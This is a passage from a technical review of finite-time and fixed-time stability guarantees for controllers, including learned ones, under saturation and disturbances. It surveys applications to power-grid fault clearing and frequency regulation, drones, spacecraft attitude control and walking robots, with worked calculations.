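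When the combined law's action is limited to ±1, the state still reaches zero in finite time from every start. The action is at its limit whenever |x| is above about 0.605, and settling from such a start takes |x(0)| + 0.89 seconds. The earlier bound of 2.5 seconds therefore holds only for starts within 1.61 of the target.

The cart's minimum time, given earlier for a force limit of 1, follows from limits on its speed. Suppose that a force of at most u_max moves the unit mass a distance d, from rest to rest, in T seconds. At time t its speed can't exceed u_max·t, because it started from rest, or u_max(T − t), because it has to stop in time. The largest distance these limits allow is u_max·T²/4, and so

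T ≥ 2√(d/u_max).

Applying full force for the first half of the time and full reverse force for the second half achieves this minimum. Halving the time requires four times the force.

A particular controller may need a higher action limit than the physical minimum. Bingöl considers x′ = u, starting at x = 1, with a tolerance of 0.001 and a deadline of 1 second, for which a limit of 0.999 is enough in principle. The square-root law with a gain of 2 needs a limit of at least 1.56. With a gain of 20, it meets the deadline at a limit of 1, with less than a thousandth of a second to spare.

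Bingöl also notes that some nonlinear systems can still be fixed-time stable when the input is limited. For example, in the system x′ = −x³ + u, the −x³ term brings the state within 1 of the target in half a second without any control, however far away it starts. The square-root law, cut off at ±1, then brings it to zero within another 2 seconds.

When the actuator has to supply that motion, as in the cart or the system x′ = u, a fixed-time guarantee under saturation can hold only over a bounded region. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* explains that the standard fixed-time Lyapunov result can't be used with input constraints, and that a modified result holds in a neighbourhood of the target. Garg and Panagou found that this neighbourhood grows with the input limit and the time allowed. Restricting the region also removes much of the advantage of fixed-time over finite-time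 stability, because a finite-time bound that is continuous in the starting state has a maximum over any closed, bounded region.

### Disturbances and model error

An unknown force, a wrong model or the approximation error of a neural network can all slow the decrease in V. Suppose that they add at most δ to V′. (For x′ = u + d with V = |x|, δ is the largest |d|.) The exponential and fractional-power conditions then become

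V′ ≤ −cV + δ and V′ ≤ −cV^a + δ.

V is guaranteed to decrease only while it is above δ/c under the exponential condition, or above (δ/c)^(1/a) under the fractional one. With a = 1/2 and δ/c = 0.01, the exponential condition leaves a residual set of V ≤ 0.01 and the fractional one leaves V ≤ 0.0001. With δ/c = 4, the residual sets are V ≤ 4 and V ≤ 16. A fractional power therefore shrinks the residual set when δ is less than c and enlarges it when δ is greater.

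V may approach the edge of this set more and more slowly, so a time bound needs some margin. The condition has the form V′ ≤ −φ(V) + δ, where φ increases with V. Wherever φ(V) is at least 2δ, V still falls at least half as fast as originally guaranteed, so it enters the set where φ(V) ≤ 2δ within twice the original time bound. For φ = cV^(1/2), that set extends to four times the residual value of V. If δ is known, this argument turns any of the finite-time or fixed-time conditions into a practical guarantee with a definite time and tolerance.

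Sliding mode control and prescribed-time control can both remove the residual at arrival. Sliding mode control uses a switching term larger than the disturbance. Prescribed-time control brings the state to zero at the deadline under a bounded disturbance, but another control law has to keep it there. In Bingöl's simulation with a disturbance of 0.05 sin 5t, the linear law u = −3x took over after the deadline, and the state oscillated with an amplitude of about 0.009.

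### Would a fast exponential controller do as well?

Bingöl's comparison appears to favour the finite-time law. To bring x from 1 to within 0.001 of the target in 1 second, the linear law u = −kx needs a gain of 6.9 and an initial action of 6.9, while the square-root law with a gain of 2 needs an action of only 2. A constant disturbance of 0.05 would hold the linear system 0.0072 from the target, outside the tolerance. In the tests with limited actuators, the linear law took more than 1 second at every limit up to 5.

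But 6.9 is the lowest gain that meets the deadline, so any saturation makes the linear law late. A much higher gain with the action cut off at ±2 does better:

| | Square root, gain 2 | Linear, gain 6.9 | Linear, gain 80, cut off at ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest action | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Time to come within 0.001 | 0.97 s | 1.00 s | 0.53 s |
| Offset under a disturbance of 0.05 | 0.00063 | 0.0072 | 0.00063 |
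| Sampled every 0.01 s | oscillates at 0.0001 | converges | converges |
| Sampled every 0.031 s | oscillates at 0.00096 | converges | oscillates at about 0.03 |

The square-root law and the linear law with gain 80 give the same action, 0.05, at a distance of 0.00063. Closer to the target, the square-root law reacts more strongly, so it rejects disturbances smaller than 0.05 better but is more sensitive to very small measurement errors. For larger disturbances, the linear law holds the state closer to the target, as long as the actuator can supply the force. The square-root law tolerates slow sampling better in this example. Raising its gain would also bring its arrival time close to the minimum of 0.5 seconds, but would enlarge its oscillation under sampling.

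An exponential controller works just as well if the starting distance has a known upper limit, the task tolerates some final error, and the sampling and sensors can support the required gain. Covering a region ten times as wide by the same deadline T adds only 2.3/T to the required decay rate, if the overshoot constant c stays the same. Having to know the limit on starting distance is less of a disadvantage because actuator limits often restrict a fixed-time guarantee to a bounded region too.

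A constant linear gain can still use far more force than necessary. To bring the cart from rest at distance 1 to within 0.01 in 1 second, the law u = −λ²x₁ − 2λx₂ needs λ = 6.6 and starts with a force of 44. Moving the cart from rest to rest in that time requires a peak force of at least 4, and without noise, the prescribed-time controller in the noise example never uses a force above 6. A linear controller that tracks a precomputed path of the same shape also needs a force of only 6, and its gain stays constant before and after the deadline.

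## What has been shown in aircraft, spacecraft, power grids and robots?

How soon a controlled system must settle depends on the field. Power grids have the clearest deadlines. Generator physics sets one deadline at a fraction of a second, and grid codes set others measured in minutes.

### A quarter of a second to clear a fault

A generator turns in step with the others on its grid. Its rotor angle δ, measured against the rest of the grid, follows the swing equation

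δ′ = ω, Mω′ = P_m − P_e − Dω,

where ω is the deviation from normal speed, M the inertia, D the damping, P_m the mechanical power that drives the rotor and P_e the electrical power it delivers. For one generator that feeds a much larger grid, P_e = P_max sin δ. A short circuit close to the generator cuts P_e to almost zero, and the rotor speeds up until circuit breakers disconnect the faulty line. The critical clearing time is the longest the fault can last without the generator falling out of step.

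This is a region-of-attraction problem. After the fault, the energy function

V = Mω²/2 − P_m(δ − δ₀) − P_max(cos δ − cos δ₀)

falls at the rate Dω², where δ₀ is the normal angle. There is a second, unstable equilibrium at π − δ₀, and the generator stays in step if V is below its value there when the breakers open. If damping is negligible and the grid is as strong after the fault as before, the largest safe angle δ_c satisfies

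cos δ_c = (π − 2δ₀) sin δ₀ − cos δ₀,

and the rotor reaches it √(2M(δ_c − δ₀)/P_m) seconds into the fault. Take a 60 Hz generator whose spinning rotor stores five seconds' worth of its rated power, with P_m at 0.8 and P_max at 1.6 times that power. Then δ₀ is 30 degrees, δ_c is 80 degrees and the critical clearing time is 0.24 seconds.

The energy argument gives no recovery time, because V′ is zero whenever ω is. The frictionless cart had the same problem.

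A controller that starts acting when the fault clears can extend this deadline only slightly, so even a fast policy can't make up for a slow circuit breaker. For example, a battery beside the generator that can absorb up to a quarter of P_m, used at full power from the moment of clearing, would raise the critical clearing time from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), emergency control in power systems often requires action within tens of milliseconds. This requirement limits the delay before the controller acts, which is separate from a bound on settling time.

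### Minutes to restore the frequency

When a power station fails, the whole grid slows down, and its frequency falls below the nominal 50 or 60 Hz. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) governs how operators must respond. Great Britain has its own version, and a table in it, *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127*, sets these values:

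| Parameter | Deviation from 50 Hz | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest momentary deviation | 0.8 Hz | |
| Recovery | within 0.5 Hz | 1 minute |
| Restoration | within 0.2 Hz | 15 minutes |

Each of the last two rows sets a tolerance and a time limit, as a practical guarantee does. Neither requires the deviation to reach exactly zero, and an exponential controller could meet both easily. For example, a deviation that starts at 0.8 Hz and decays exponentially at a rate of 0.0078 per second is within 0.5 Hz after one minute and within 0.001 Hz after 15 minutes.

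The limit in the first row is harder to meet. If a grid's rotors store four seconds' worth of its power and the grid suddenly loses 5 percent of its generation, the frequency starts to fall at 0.31 Hz per second. With no response from other sources, it passes the 0.8 Hz limit after 2.6 seconds. With half the stored energy, as in a grid where wind and solar power have replaced many of the spinning generators, it takes 1.3 seconds. A bound on settling time doesn't ensure that the frequency stays within this limit, because the state can take any value before it settles.

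Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) works to similar figures. Its *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* gives limits of 49.5 to 50.5 Hz in steady state and 49.2 to 50.5 Hz after a credible loss, such as the disconnection of a generator. The narrower range of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz is only an internal guideline for routine conditions.

Grid operators also judge their performance by counting how often, or for how long, the frequency strays too far. For February 2026, NESO (2026) reported no instance in which the frequency was more than 0.3 Hz from 50 Hz for over 60 seconds. For continental Europe, the *LFC Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives 13,922 minutes outside the standard frequency range in 2025, against a target of at most 15,000. The grid therefore met its target even though the frequency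 was out of range for about 2.6 percent of the year. A statistical statement about settling times would fit this kind of rule better than a worst-case proof.

### Learned frequency controllers with a stability proof

Several groups have trained neural networks to control grid frequency and proved the resulting system stable. They usually guarantee stability by construction, by making the network monotone so that its output always rises with its input. This approach goes back at least to *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020), which covers the first stage of control, which aims to stop the frequency from drifting further.

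The reason it works is easy to see with one generator. Suppose that the controller removes power u(ω), and let ω* be the speed at which the system comes to rest. The controller then contributes

−(ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

to the derivative of an energy function. If u is increasing, this is never positive, whatever else training has done to the network. The controller acts as extra friction.

Secondary control restores the frequency to its nominal value. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) combines a learned policy with a classical integral controller, which adds up past frequency deviations and differences in cost between generators. The integral part guarantees that the frequency returns to nominal and that the generators share the load at the lowest cost. Reinforcement learning determines how the integrals translate into power, which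 affects how the frequency moves as it recovers. The paper proves that the controlled system is stable.

Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, come closest to giving a recovery time. They write the desired steady state as the solution to an optimisation problem and design the controller so that it and the grid together solve the problem by a standard method. A monotone network then converts one of the controller's internal variables into power. The closed loop converges from every starting state in their linearised model of the grid.

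Their Lyapunov function has the same weakness as the energy function above. V contains the errors in the speeds, the angle differences and all the controller's internal variables, but V′ contains only terms in the speeds and the variable that the network transforms. V′ can therefore be zero at states far from equilibrium, so V′ ≤ −cV can't hold.

To get a rate, Yu and colleagues add to the training loss a penalty that grows with time,

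R = ∫ e^(αt)|ω(t)|² dt, integrated from 0 to T,

and prove that if R converges as T goes to infinity, the frequency deviation decays exponentially at a rate of at least α/2. They train with α = 3, so the deviation would shrink tenfold every 1.5 seconds. They concede that the condition can't be fully achieved in practice. A simulation has a finite T, and over a finite time R is finite for any trajectory that doesn't blow up, including one that never settles.

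A known value of R over all future time would be worth having, because it limits how long the frequency can misbehave. While the deviation is larger than r, the integrand is at least r²e^(αt), so after time t the deviation can exceed r for at most

R·e^(−αt)/r² seconds in total.

With R = 10, α = 3 and r = 0.01, the bound is 0.03 seconds after the first five seconds. But it holds only for the trajectory that produced R. A guarantee would need a single value of R that covers every disturbance that could occur on the grid, and training gives values only for the disturbances sampled.

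Yu and colleagues tested the controller on a simulation of the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of the New England grid with ten generators. After a sudden disturbance at five points, the system converged in 4.4 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for the same design with a linear function in place of the neural network. The largest frequency deviation was 6 percent smaller and the control cost was 8 percent lower. The comparison covers only one disturbance and doesn't include the tolerance that counts as convergence.

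### A rate hidden in a matrix inequality

Wind turbines can help in the first seconds after a loss by releasing some of the energy in their spinning blades and rotors. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, train a network to control this support in a small grid of diesel generators and wind turbines. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they first have an optimiser compute the best response to each of many sampled load changes, within limits on frequency and power, and then train the network to imitate those responses.

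The stability proof is part of the training. Each activation function, such as tanh, has an output between zero and its input, a bound that can be written as a quadratic inequality. The condition that V = xᵀPx decreases is also quadratic once the weights are fixed. Combining the two gives a single matrix that depends on the weights and P. If all its eigenvalues are negative, V falls at every step.

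Kamal and colleagues ask only for a decrease, but this kind of proof always contains a rate. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is −ε, then V falls by at least ε|x|² per step. Since V is at most λ_max|x|², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of P, it follows that

V(next) ≤ (1 − ε/λ_max)V(now).

This is the condition of Yang and colleagues with κ = ε/λ_max, and the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P convert it into a bound on distance. Computing a certified recovery time after training would therefore take only a few lines of arithmetic.

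However, that time would apply to the model used in the proof, which is linear and has four state variables. The inequality also leaves out the load change that the controller is meant to handle. The proof doesn't cover the frequency limits either. The optimiser respects them, but the network only approximates the optimiser. In detailed simulations of a 33-node grid, the frequency stayed close to its limits even with several turbines acting independently.

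None of these proofs gives a recovery time in seconds. Roy Chowdhury and Sarangan's fixed-time voltage controller comes with one, but it has no learned part.

### Recovery times without a proof

The most detailed recovery times for a learned grid controller come from work with no stability proof. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) place a battery and a small policy network at each generator of the simulated 39-bus system. Each network receives its generator's speed and angle, its last command, and the speeds of the two generators with the strongest electrical connection to its generator. The researchers train the networks with PPO and periodically average their weights, then each network adapts to its own generator again.

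In the tests, a short circuit lasts 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 seconds. Breakers then disconnect a line, and the controllers start at that moment. Eight fault locations and three durations give 24 trials. The table compares the average recovery time with that of a classical controller that uses measurements from the whole grid. The last three faults were not in the training set.

| Fault | Classical, centralised | Learned, local |
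|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 s | 3.0 s |
| 2 | 38.9 s | 11.4 s |
| 3 | 48.8 s | 31.0 s |
| 4 | 65.6 s | 20.5 s |
| 5 | 39.7 s | 1.1 s |
| 6 (new) | 45.0 s | 9.9 s |
| 7 (new) | 57.9 s | 7.1 s |
| 8 (new) | 20.3 s | 11.6 s |

The learned controller recovered in all 24 trials, on average in 11.95 seconds instead of 43.24, and used a seventh to a fourteenth of the power. A classical controller restricted to local measurements never recovered. (Oddly, that is the controller the networks imitated at the start of training.)

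Recovery here means that every generator's speed stays within 1 percent of normal for 20 consecutive steps, or 0.2 seconds. That is short compared with the swings of a large grid. If the generators swing with a period of 2 seconds, their speeds pass through the 1 percent band together twice per cycle, and a swing of up to 3.2 percent stays inside it for 0.2 seconds each time, so the test could count a continuing oscillation as a recovery. The plotted example, fault 7, does settle, within about 6 seconds.

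The reward includes a bonus for recovering, with 2 extra points for each second saved, but discounting removes most of its value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a simulation step of 0.01 seconds, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for only 0.004 percent of its value if the networks act at every step. Early in a 31-second recovery, the discounted bonus is then smaller than the one-step penalty for a single generator at the edge of the band. The policies must therefore have learned fast recovery mainly from the penalties on speed and angle.

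There is no theoretical bound to compare these times with, and they don't establish an empirical limit either. The trials cover only a fixed grid of cases, and the published times are averages over the three durations, so the slowest single recovery may have taken longer than 31 seconds. The simulation also leaves out communication delays and corrupted measurements, which Al-Refai and colleagues list as future work. Computing the action takes only 0.056 milliseconds per generator, but the relevant standard allows measurements to be delayed by up to 33 milliseconds at 60 reports per second.

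### Aircraft and drones

An aircraft in a spin must recover before it hits the ground. In Sayyed and Sinha's F-18 simulations, sliding mode control alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer to recover than the learned policy. At a descent rate of 100 metres per second, the aircraft would lose another 800 to 1,000 metres of altitude in that time. Their theorem doesn't bound the recovery time, so a pilot can't use it to find the lowest safe altitude at which to start recovery.

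Fixed-time learned controllers have reached hardware on drones. *Fixed-time concurrent learning-based robust approximate optimal control* (2025) trains a policy, a critic and a model of the system's unknown parameters while the system runs. The learning law reuses stored data, as do the fixed-time critics in adaptive control. The method treats tracking as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower gives its best response, and it optimises ordinary performance and resistance to disturbances one after the other. It was tested in a numerical simulation and on a physical drone.

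Tan, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-time hierarchical game-based unmanned aerial-ground vehicle docking control*, apply the same kind of game to landing a drone on a moving ground vehicle. The ground vehicle leads and the drone follows. They prove that the learning converges, and that the game converges to its equilibrium, within a fixed time. They also report good tracking and safe landings in experiments with a real drone and ground vehicle.

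The abstracts of both papers report success but give no bound in seconds, measured settling time or number of flights. The experiments are evidence that the controllers run on real drones with real sensors. A test of the fixed-time theorem would need to compare measured settling times with predicted ones for flights starting from several distances.

The first paper's abstract also claims fixed-time convergence despite actuator saturation, but for the drone's position this can hold only within a limited region. A drone limited to 20 degrees of tilt can accelerate sideways at about 3.6 m/s². By the cart's minimum-time formula, it therefore needs at least 1.1 seconds to move 1 metre from rest to rest, and at least 10.5 seconds to move 100 metres. The fixed-time bound may still hold for the network's weights, which are not subject to actuator saturation.

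Suppose that a drone docking with a vehicle is 1 metre above it, descends at 0.5 m/s and has to reduce a sideways error from 50 centimetres to 5 before it touches down. It has 2 seconds, so exponential decay at 1.15 per second is enough without a fixed-time bound. The drone could also wait to descend until it is above the pad, and then its only firm deadline is when its battery runs out. A fixed-time bound would be more useful when the drone can't wait, for example because the vehicle is about to enter a tunnel.

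### Spacecraft

A spacecraft has to turn to point its antennas, instruments and solar panels, and its deadline for turning depends on the mission. It may have to turn before it passes over a ground station or before its batteries run down.

*Fixed-Time Fault-Tolerant Optimal Attitude Control of Spacecraft With Performance Constraint* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to stabilise a spacecraft's attitude despite failed or weakened actuators and outside disturbances. Earlier optimal controllers of this type guaranteed only that the error ends up bounded. Xiao and colleagues combine the learned controller with an estimator that converges in fixed time, and prove that both the closed loop and the errors in the network's weights are fixed-time stable. The weight update doesn't need persistent excitation, so the spacecraft doesn't have to keep moving for the controller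 to learn.

They tested the controller in numerical simulation only. So there is no flight or laboratory measurement to compare with the bound.

The fault affects any time bound because it reduces the available torque. By the same argument as for the cart, a body with moment of inertia J and maximum torque τ needs at least 2√(Jθ/τ) seconds to turn through an angle θ, starting and ending at rest. For a small satellite with J = 10 kg·m² and τ = 0.1 N·m, a turn of 60 degrees takes at least 20 seconds. If a fault halves the torque, the minimum rises to 29 seconds, so a 25-second bound that held before the fault would be physically impossible to meet afterward.

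Xiao and colleagues also impose a performance constraint, which requires the attitude error to stay inside a prescribed envelope. They transform the constrained error into an unconstrained variable. In the usual version of this technique, the envelope narrows with time and the new variable goes to infinity as the error approaches the envelope's edge, so proving that the variable stays finite also proves that the error never leaves the envelope.

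Such an envelope is itself a time guarantee, whether or not the fixed-time theorem applies. If its half-width is 0.99e^(−0.5t) + 0.01 radians, the error is below 0.02 radians after 9.2 seconds. But the error must start inside the envelope, which limits the starting states. This is less restrictive for attitude than for position, since no attitude is more than 180 degrees from the target. The spin rate has no such bound, and a torque τ needs at least Jω/τ seconds to stop a body with moment of inertia J spinning at rate ω.

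### Robots

A walking robot can fall if it reacts too slowly, and a simple model shows how quickly it must react. While the robot stands on one foot, its centre of mass at height h moves roughly like an inverted pendulum, x″ = (g/h)x, where x is the horizontal distance from the foot and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With k = √(g/h), the quantity ξ = x + x′/k satisfies ξ′ = kξ, so it grows exponentially until the robot puts its other foot down at distance ξ from the first.

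For h = 0.9 metres, k is 3.3 per second. If a push moves ξ to 10 centimetres from the foot and the longest possible step is 50 centimetres, the robot has 0.49 seconds to step, though it can take longer to return to its normal gait afterwards. A proof that the robot eventually returns to that gait is useful only if it accounts for the 0.49-second limit, for example through the region of attraction.

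The available hardware evidence doesn't include a measured settling time alongside a proved bound. *Concertorl* measured performance during learning on its two-wing rig, and Mirzaee and Kazemi tested their exoskeleton controller only in simulation.

A useful hardware test can be small. If 59 runs from random starts all converge within the bound, the statistics given earlier for test runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 5 percent of such runs would exceed it. These runs would also show how loose the bound is for typical starts. Some further runs should begin where the theory predicts the slowest convergence. A single run that exceeds the bound by more than the measurement error proves that the robot violates one of the theorem's assumptions.
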